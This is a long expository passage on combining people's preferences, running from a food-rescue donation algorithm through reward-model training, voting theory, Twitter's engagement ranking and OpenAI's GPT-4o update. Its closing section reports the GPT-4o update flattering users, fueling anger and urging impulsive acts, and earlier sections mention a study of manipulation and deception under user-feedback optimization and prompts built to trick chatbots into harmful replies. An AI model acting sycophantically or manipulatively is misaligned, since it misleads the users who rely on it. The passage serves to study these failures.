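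The staff still had more power than their share of the votes suggests. If each group voted as a bloc in a choice between two recipients, the staff would need only one other group to win, while the other three would have to vote together to beat them. The groups with 24, 19 and 11 votes would therefore have equal power. In practice, people within a group disagreed and the algorithm ranked hundreds of recipients, so the effect would be weaker.

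The participants set the weights, but the researchers had already decided that there would be four groups, that the average proposal would be binding and that each person's proposal would count equally. Baum's problem recurs here, because a vote on voting power needs its own rule about who votes. A group that nobody invited, such as the pantries' clients, can't propose a weight for itself.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) cite the food project in *Power to the People?* as an example of participation in building algorithms. They also repeat Sherry Arnstein's general warning that participation without a redistribution of power lets those in charge claim to have considered everyone while only some benefit. The food project did better than that, since the participants' models determine the ranking directly. But the charity's staff hold the largest block of votes, choose from the ranked list,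 and could stop using the algorithm at any time.

Lee and colleagues think that participants could hardly gain by misrepresenting their views, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too optimistic. A small pantry gains from any extra weight given to small recipients, whatever the donation. With three votes in a hundred, its director couldn't gain much alone, but a larger group of recipients with the same interest might.

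### Effects on donations and on the participants

The researchers ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
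| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = all to one recipient) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas. It also slightly shortened the distances, which is encouraging because the charity had feared that fairness would mean longer drives. But the simulation assumed that every chosen recipient would take the food and that a volunteer would collect it. It did exclude recipients that didn't handle the type of food or weren't open for long enough, but dispatchers probably worked around other obstacles that the records don't show.

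It also can't show that consulting stakeholders caused the improvement. Picking recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so almost any method that didn't rely on dispatchers' memories would have spread the food more evenly. Random choice wouldn't favor poorer areas, but a simple formula written by two staff members might. To measure what participation added, the researchers would have needed to test such a formula.

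In interviews, participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in the charity. Eight came to view the charity more favorably, some because they had found the decisions so hard themselves. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the volunteers' models that many gave recipients' needs as much weight. One volunteer lost some trust after seeing that the staff put little weight on poverty and food access, though she still considered the algorithm fair. The participants stayed with the project for months and gave their opinions to the researchers who ran it, so their views are likely to be more favorable than those of stakeholders in general.

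Lee and colleagues connected the tool to the software that 412 Food Rescue already used and described deployment as their next step. It is unclear whether dispatchers ever relied on it for real donations. In *People Over Algorithms*, written for Food Rescue Hero, a nonprofit that makes software for food rescue organizations, Ridge argues that people should stay at the center of these decisions because local knowledge beats any algorithm. This view is compatible with a tool that only makes recommendations, but it doesn't suggest much enthusiasm for letting models vote.

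### Minorities over many decisions

Unlike a one-time election, a matching algorithm applies the same weights to thousands of donations, so if it slightly favors the majority's priorities, the minority may lose nearly every time. Later researchers have used the food data to study how to combine people's views, and their methods differ greatly in what they offer a minority.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, infer from past decisions how a decision maker trades one person's good against another's. Suppose each option gives person *i* a benefit *u*ᵢ, and person *i* has weight *w*ᵢ. They assume that the decision maker ranks options by

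$$M(u) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

and they learn *p*. At *p* = 1 this is the average benefit, which a utilitarian would maximize. As *p* falls, the worst-off person matters more, until at minus infinity nobody else counts. Take two people with equal weights and a choice between benefits of (4, 1) and (2, 2). With *p* = 1 the first option wins by 2.5 to 2, but with *p* = −1 the second wins by 2 to 1.6. They tie at *p* = 0, where the formula becomes a product, so a single choice shows whether *p* is above or below zero.

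Pardeshi and colleagues prove how much data is enough to learn such a function. When the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. This does not guarantee that minorities are protected, since the method would learn a decision maker's neglect of them as accurately as her concern. Applying the method to the food data is also a problem, because Lee and colleagues' models score how good a stakeholder thinks a donation is for society, not how much the stakeholder gains. A low *p* would therefore protect the participant who rates the outcome lowest, who could be a donor with plenty to eat.

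Baharav and colleagues do aim at a guarantee for minorities. They call a rule *proportional* if a group that makes up 40 percent of the voters agrees, over the long run, with at least 40 percent of the rule's pairwise comparisons. They treat each person's weights as an arrow, so that people with the same priorities point the same way and people with opposite priorities point 180 degrees apart. If the options' features are spread evenly in all directions, two sets of weights agree on a share of comparisons equal to

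$$1 - \frac{\text{angle between them}}{180^\circ}$$

The usual way to combine such weights is to average them, which can leave a minority with nothing. The *angular mean* instead picks the direction that minimizes the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. For a majority of 60 percent and a minority of 40 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the two groups | Minority's agreement under the ordinary average | Under the angular mean |
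|---|---|---|
| 120° | 56% | 60% |
| 170° | 16% | 43% |
| 180° | 0% | 40% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is proportional for any number of groups if the features are spread evenly. The features of real recipients are not, since poor areas also have low incomes, but the angular mean remained proportional in tests with other distributions.

The guarantee can produce an odd result. Suppose 60 percent of voters care only about favoring large recipients and 40 percent care only about favoring small ones. The angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's arrow, so it puts a weight of 0.31 on size and 0.95 on something neither group cares about, perhaps travel time. A preference for long drives would be just as proportional as a preference for short ones. The minority gets its 40 percent mostly because the rule gives little weight to the issue in dispute. Exact opposition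 is an extreme case, but it is also the case where the ordinary average does worst.

Agreement over the long run doesn't ensure a fair share in each decision. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality within every batch of options, though the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow. Proportional Sequential Borda, a different rule, comes much closer. It puts the Borda winner first, reduces each voter's weight according to how much she contributed to that win, and repeats this for each following place. In a batch of ten options, which has 45 pairs, a 40 percent minority is certain to agree with the ranking on at least 18 pairs. But voters' influence changes from one place in the ranking to the next, so the result is harder to explain than a fixed list of weights. Also, only one recipient gets each donation, so a minority could get its full share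 of agreement on pantries ranked too low to receive any food.

The choice of rule hardly mattered on the original food data. Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on the models of 19 participants, giving each an equal vote, and even the participant who fared worst agreed with about 58 percent of the comparisons. The participants' priorities were similar enough for any sensible rule to work. For instance, all favored poorer areas and differed mainly in how much.

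The rules' results diverged only when the researchers used just the two most divisive features. The worst-served participant then agreed with about 9 percent of comparisons under the Borda count, 15 percent under the angular mean and 30 percent under the sequential rule. All three figures satisfy proportionality, because one voter in 19 is entitled to only about 5 percent. A random ranking would agree with her half the time, so the guarantee protects very small groups from little more than being almost entirely ignored.

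## Chatbot reward models: one objective fitted to many people

The food charity's algorithm keeps a separate model of each stakeholder, so anyone can check who outvoted whom. Chatbot developers usually fit a single reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons, and the fitting process settles disagreements by a rule that nobody chose.

Suppose 100 users ask a college-admissions assistant for help, and its reply has room for one more paragraph. Answer A adds essay tips, which are worth 1 to each of 60 users and nothing to the other 40. Answer B explains a grant for low-income students, which is worth 5 to each of those 40 and nothing to the 60. If all the users pick the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives

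$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{60}{40} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The reward model therefore favors A, with a total benefit of 60, over B, with 200. This example adapts one from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), in which an assistant trained mostly on feedback from richer students gives less information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program.

Reinforcement learning can magnify a gap as small as 0.41. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the penalty for moving away from that model has strength β = 1, the ideal trained model gives A 60 percent of the time, rising to 98 percent at β = 0.1.

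The totals of 60 and 200 are meaningful only if benefits can be compared between people, so that a gain of 5 for a poorer student outweighs a gain of 1 for a richer one. Counting votes doesn't require such comparisons. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates, offers some support for adding benefits up. It shows that if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, society treats people alike, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual benefits. But the theorem doesn't give a way to put two people's benefits on the same scale. A rough comparison seems safe here, since missing a grant can keep someone out of college, while skipping an irrelevant paragraph takes seconds.

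Even developers who accept the assumption can't calculate the totals from the comparisons. If the grant were worth only 0.1 to each of the 40, they would make the same choices, but A would then be better, by 60 to 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options by average benefit using only data on which option each person prefers, however many comparisons the data include.

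### Why training amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that standard reward training ranks replies by their Borda count, the rule that the food charity's algorithm applies openly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training lowers its penalty by raising the score of any reply that wins more often than the model predicts, and lowering the score of any that wins less often. It stops when, for every reply *y*,

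$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_y - r_z))} = \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \text{ preferred to } z)$$

where *z* runs over the replies that *y* might face. The left side rises with *y*'s score, so a reply that wins more often on average must end up with a higher score. The average on the right is the Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets every reply have its own score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

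As with the pantries, the Borda count favors broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. For chatbot replies, Halpern and colleagues note the standard criticism that this rewards blandness.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one. The developers then add a copy of the blunt reply with a typo, and everyone prefers the clean version to the copy. The gentle reply still beats each blunt reply 60 percent of the time. The clean blunt reply beats the gentle one 40 percent of the time and its copy 100 percent of the time, an average of 70 percent. The clean blunt reply now scores highest, although no user has changed their preference between gentle and blunt replies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work showing that weighting the comparisons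 suitably can make training robust to such copies.

Developers sometimes ask several annotators to compare each pair of replies and keep only the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A reply that wins 51 to 49 gets as much credit as one that wins 99 to 1, so the size of the minority doesn't affect the ranking.

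### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a student's income. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns an average μ and a spread σ for each reply, and predicts

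$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

A wide spread indicates that people judged the reply by different standards. More data won't remove the spread, because it comes from disagreement among people rather than uncertainty about the estimate.

The researchers tested this on a data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard applied to each comparison. When the researchers trained on one standard at a time, differences between replies explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 percent for harmlessness. On the combined data the figure fell to 53 percent, so the method detected that relevant information was missing.

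The researchers then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25 percent of the prompts. A distributional model that rated each reply by the bottom 1 percent of its score range did so for 13 percent, and was about as accurate at recognizing helpful replies (66 percent against 68). Without this cautious scoring, the distributional models did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these scores.

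Caution makes sense when one interpretation of a reply is dangerous, but it wouldn't help the low-income students, because the bottom of the range reflects the users who gain least from the grant information. The method can show developers that people disagree about a reply, but someone still has to find out who disagrees and why.

### Condorcet cycles and Arrow's theorem

With three or more replies, there may be no majority view for a reward model to learn. Suppose the nursing applicant's assistant can send a gentle reply that names no faults, a brief one that names two, or a full one that names all twelve. Three equally large groups of applicants rank them as follows:

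| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gentle | brief | full |
| 2 | brief | full | gentle |
| 3 | full | gentle | brief |

Two-thirds of the applicants prefer gentle to brief, two-thirds prefer brief to full, and two-thirds prefer full to gentle. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. No set of scores can match these majorities, because whichever reply scored highest, two-thirds of the applicants would prefer another. Bradley–Terry training gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

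*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair unless the majority's preferences contain a cycle. It also shows that cycles arise under mild conditions. If three people rank three replies at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 6 percent, and it grows with the number of replies.

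Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, extends the problem beyond majority voting. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and it considers five conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings people might hold.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
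- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

With at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions, but a rule can meet any four, so the choice is which one to give up. Idealized reward training meets all but the fourth, as the example of the copy with a typo showed.

Several of the conditions need not apply to a chatbot. Arrow's rules use only rankings. If developers could measure people's benefits on a common scale, they could add them up and satisfy the other conditions, with the fourth applied to benefits instead of rankings. The difficulty would then be measuring those benefits. Developers also may not need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. If each applicant has an ideal level of bluntness and likes replies less the further they are from it, majority voting never produces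 a cycle. The cycle above depends on group 3 ranking the middle option last. Finally, a chatbot only has to choose one reply, though a reward model does rank every possible reply.

The theorem also does not apply to the grant example, because a simple majority vote between two options meets all five conditions. The problem in that example is that a vote does not measure how much people gain.

### When training overrides a unanimous preference

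Real reward models have to score replies that nobody has judged, so they rely on features that replies share instead of giving each reply an independent score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied whether models that score a reply by adding up its features with fixed weights meet two modest requirements. *Pareto optimality*, Arrow's third condition, requires the result to respect any preference everyone shares. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the result to match the majority on every pair whenever the model can produce a ranking that does so. They proved that standard training and many similar training objectives can violate both.

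A simplified version of their construction uses two features, reassurance and detail. Three-quarters of annotators like both but give detail three times the weight of reassurance. The other quarter dislike reassurance and don't care about detail.

| Reply | Reassurance | Detail | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.51 |
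| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.76 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.08 |

Suppose each annotator always picks the reply with the higher value. Fitting the model to comparisons of P, Q and R gives reassurance a weight of 0.76 and detail a weight of 0. All the annotators prefer S to R, the majority because it is more detailed and the minority because it is less reassuring, but the model scores S lower than R. S was not in the training comparisons, but Ge and colleagues show that the same reversal can occur even if the data include every annotator's complete ranking of all the replies. When two replies are very similar, ranking them wrongly adds little to the training loss, so the more contested comparisons determine the weights.

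Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both violations. It ranks replies by how many others they beat in majority votes, as far as the model's features allow, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and don't show that the rule would produce a better chatbot. A large neural network can learn new features, which may make reversals rarer. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical training method that produced fewer violations of both requirements than the standard method, on synthetic data and on real preferences that included cycles. The new method still uses fixed weights, and the paper suggests extending it to more flexible models in future work.

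### How far average benefit can fall short

The grant example assumed that people always pick the answer that is better for them. The kidney studies found that people waver when a choice is close, and how often they waver gives some information about how strongly they feel. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the benefits in the example, the 60 who prefer essay tips pick them only 73 percent of the time, while the 40 who prefer the grant pick it 99.3 percent of the time. Essay tips then win just 44 percent of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly favors the grant. But this works only if people with the same amount to gain waver equally often, because a careless annotator's choices look the same as those of one who hardly cares.

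Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit training can lose even when that assumption holds. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. Each person's benefits lie between 0 and 1, and a constant *k* describes how decisively people choose. At *k* = 5, a person choosing between a reply worth 1 to her and a reply worth 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time. If the first reply is worth only 0.1 to her, she picks it 62 percent of the time.

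Suppose 20 percent of users gain 1 from reply A, and the other 80 percent gain 0.1 from reply B. The comparisons split almost exactly in half, so they give no reason to choose A. Yet A's average benefit is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. The minority's choices can hardly become more one-sided than 99 percent, so the data understate how much they gain. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

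$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible replies. This is about 2.5 at *k* = 5 and only 1.08 at *k* = 1, so the danger is greatest when people choose decisively.

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this limit, or 6.4 at *k* = 5. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with *k*. In the researchers' example, nearly all the comparisons involve a reply that the starting model almost never gives. The scores of the two replies it does give therefore depend mostly on how each compares with the rare one, and the worse of the two can score higher. These are worst cases, and the researchers leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared replies come from the starting model itself, as they often do in practice.

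*Nash learning from human feedback* matches the limit. It compares replies with each other rather than scoring them one by one. It trains a model whose replies people prefer, on average, at least half the time to those of any rival model about as close to the starting model. When preferences form the three-way cycle, the trained model can give each reply a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explores the voting rule behind this idea. But Nash learning has no better information about how strongly people feel. If the 60 users who want essay tips always choose them, the model will always give essay tips.

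### How much people disagree about chatbots

This matters only if people disagree substantially about replies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of Britons and Americans roughly matched to the census. Participants described their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to discuss their values or something controversial in some conversations. At the start of each conversation, participants rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale.

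No model satisfied most people. In the American sample, even the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others. Differences in values explain only part of this disagreement, because people also asked different questions and the replies varied in quality by chance. But people also disagreed when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

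The researchers also simulated letting small groups pick one model for everyone. Models chosen by a hundred white Americans served the population as a whole at least as well as models chosen by a hundred representative Americans, but they served people who weren't white worse, which an average over the whole population would hide. PRISM itself includes only English speakers, and its sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

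Meta's researchers found a further problem in the replies that annotators get to compare. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant picked one of four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. For most requests, two of the replies expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, and a third was balanced. The fourth was a language model's normal reply.

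Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. The main analysis left out cases in which people chose the model's normal reply, so 41 percent may be too low. The result is still good evidence that the models express a narrower range of values than the public holds.

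This narrowness limits what a model can learn in training. A user who would like a bereavement message to mention her faith can't show that preference if all four replies are secular. Asking a model for four replies with diverse values, instead of sampling four independently, raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15 to 60 percent. Models fine-tuned on the more varied replies then expressed a chosen value more than the original model did in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, versus close to 50 percent for models fine-tuned on independently sampled replies. An AI judge both labeled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied replies make values learnable, but not that users would like the fine-tuned models' replies.

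Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build the Community Alignment data set, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM each prompt had one annotator, so researchers could rarely tell whether two people disagreed or had asked different things.

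### What each remedy gives up

In the grant example, the proposed remedies treat the same people quite differently. The table assumes that developers know the benefits and that training has no penalty. A method may also give each answer some of the time.

| Method | Share of replies with essay tips | Average gain, the 60 | Average gain, the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 100% | 1 | 0 | 60 |
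| Largest total benefit | 0% | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 83 |
| Follow a randomly chosen user | 60% | 0.6 | 2 | 116 |
| Largest total, with a limit on harm | 30% | 0.3 | 3.5 | 158 |
| A separate model for each group | each gets its choice | 1 | 5 | 260 |

**Protecting the worst-off group.** MaxMin-RLHF (Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward model for each group and trains the chatbot to raise the lowest group's reward. In the example, it equalizes the two groups but greatly reduces the total. The low-income students do better than under the pooled model but much worse than under most alternatives, because the method gives priority to whoever gains least, even if they have little at stake. It also needs enough data from each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF's replies got worse for a minority as its share of the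 annotators shrank, so the method may give the least protection to the groups that most need it. The paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share what they learn.

**Several models.** Separate models do best in the table because nobody has to compromise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the disadvantage of a single model as a loss of option value. Training for one set of priorities discards replies that suit other priorities, whereas a system that keeps a range of replies can choose among them once it knows the user's priorities. But the system has to learn those priorities, and if it mistakes a low-income student for a rich one, it won't mention the grant. Developers also give up a common standard, which matters when a reply affects other people. The objections to one model per person apply here too.

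**One model that presents several views.** Researchers call this *Overton pluralism*, after the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. One sentence about the grant would help the 40 students and take the others a few seconds to read, so this may be the best solution in the example. It works less well for the nursing applicant, because a gentle reply does little good once she has read the blunt one beside it. A system that has to act, say by choosing who gets a kidney, can't act on conflicting views at once.

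Success is also hard to measure. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent tests. OvertonBench uses people's judgments to check which viewpoints a reply represents, and PluralEval compares replies with opinions from real online discussions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views, including ones that nobody holds. Developers would therefore have to check that people support the views and decide whose support counts.

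**Explicit voting rules.** Developers can also fit a model to each person and combine the models by a stated rule, as the food charity did. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to convert goals for people's welfare into training objectives. A developer could maximize total benefit while limiting how much anyone loses compared with a coin toss between the answers. The table uses a limit of 0.2. This kind of limit seems the most attractive compromise here, since it gives the low-income students most of what they need without ignoring everyone else. But it requires measuring benefits on a scale that is comparable across people, which their choices between answers don't provide on their own. The method also assumes that benefits are weighted sums of known features. The researchers illustrated such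 rules with real preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems.

Few of these methods are established. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work linking them to voting theory as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". Their main advantage so far is making the trade-off visible. Developers who use pooled training usually don't know that they have chosen the top row of the table.

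### Incentives to misreport

Once people know that their answers shape a system, some may gain by answering dishonestly. In the pantry example, B beat A 7 points to 6. If two of the three stakeholders who favored A had falsely put B last, B would have fallen to 5 points and A would have won. Since reward training approximates the same rule, an annotator can help her favorite reply by marking its closest rival below replies she thinks are worse.

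Methods that account for how strongly people feel give them a reason to misstate it. If developers maximize total benefit, everyone gains by exaggerating. If they protect the worst-off group, people gain by understating how much they benefit. In the grant example, if the 60 users claimed to gain only 0.1 from essay tips, MaxMin-RLHF would give them essay tips 98 percent of the time instead of 83. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves the general point with two annotators and two replies. The first reply is worth 0.5 to each annotator, and the second is worth 0.75 to one and 0.375 to the other. If both answer honestly, the first reply is chosen because its lowest value is higher. But the annotator who prefers the second can get it by claiming, for instance, that the first is worthless to her.

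A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following a randomly chosen person is strategyproof, since whoever is chosen does best by having told the truth. Holding a separate vote on each choice the system will face is also strategyproof. Both methods resist exaggeration because they don't take into account how much people care, but the low-income students needed that information to be counted. In the example, following a random user gives a total benefit of 116, compared with 200 for the grant. Another proposal, Median-of-MLEs, works directly with noisy comparisons and is only approximately strategyproof.

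These proofs show that people have a motive to lie, but not that they act on it. A paid annotator who will never use the chatbot has little to gain from lying, but a test-preparation company would have much more to gain if it could submit thousands of comparisons to an admissions assistant that recommends ways to prepare.

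## Ratings and clicks: learning from users of deployed systems

A company that runs a chatbot can learn from its own users as well as from paid annotators. The nursing applicant might click the thumbs-up under a gentle reply, abandon a blunt one halfway through, or come back three times in an evening. Economists call preferences shown through behavior *revealed preferences* and those reported when asked *stated preferences*. A thumbs-up falls somewhere in between because it is an opinion, but people give it on impulse and only when they feel like it.

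*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons for developers' growing interest in user feedback: it is free, satisfied users tend to use a product more, and a system can use it to adapt to each person. The feedback also comes from the people the system serves. The applicant knows what she wanted, while InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what users wanted. But she rates the reply that evening, months before she finds out whether it helped her get into nursing school.

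### Twitter's feed and what its users said they wanted

Social media companies have relied heavily on this kind of data. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this ranking matched what users said they wanted.

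Earlier studies had found that angry tweets get more engagement, but people may choose to follow angry accounts, so this doesn't show what the algorithm adds. To isolate its effect, Milli and colleagues compared two timelines for each person. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it was hostile to the other side.

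The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations:

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
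| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.75 would mean that a random political tweet from Twitter's ranking was angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 70 percent of the time. A difference of 0.06 would mean that people preferred the tweet from Twitter's ranking 52 percent of the time.

Ranking by engagement did slightly better overall in the audit than showing the newest tweets, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is useless as a guide to what people want. But the ranking failed on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that measured only time would have missed this failure.

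Angry replies may be part of the explanation. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more of these posts. Reply counts don't show whether people replied out of interest or anger. The researchers say their findings fit this explanation, but that it still needs a causal test.

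The audit was limited to two weeks of the feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets' emotions and politics and got similar results, so the findings about content probably don't depend on readers' biases.

### The cost of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she was indifferent, and kept the top ten. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's ranking.

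But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also removed attacks on the reader's own side while leaving about as many attacks on her opponents. People who get what they ask for may therefore see less of what their opponents think. Whether this is harmful depends partly on people outside the study, who are also affected by how a voter sees her opponents.

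This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility toward opponents fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. The researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter had selected about half of those for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their choices differed from an engagement-maximizing feed more than a random order did, but they saw a similar amount of news from across the political divide.

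Platforms can also set their own standard. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that gave less prominence to the most frequent posters and to toxic posts reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Platforms can also interview users. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred feeds built from interviews 48 percent of the time and the baseline 29 percent of the time.

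### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

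OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a share *v* of the total weight, the flattering reply scores higher when

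$$0.6(1-v) + 0.9v > 0.8(1-v) + 0.5v$$

which is true whenever *v* is more than one-third. At 30 percent the frank reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69, but at 40 percent the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply training favors.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The update generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared the results with the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

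The A/B tests were a poor check on the new training signal because they also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model learns to get a thumbs-up by flattering people, an A/B test based on those ratings will record the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers were more useful because their judgment didn't depend on the ratings.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among personalities.

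OpenAI's account is the best evidence about the cause because only OpenAI could examine the training. But it is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Research on other models also gives reason for caution about blaming the ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a small open model called SmolLM3 validated users in 19 percent of replies before it learned to imitate example replies and in 81 percent afterward. Preference training came next and lowered the figure slightly.

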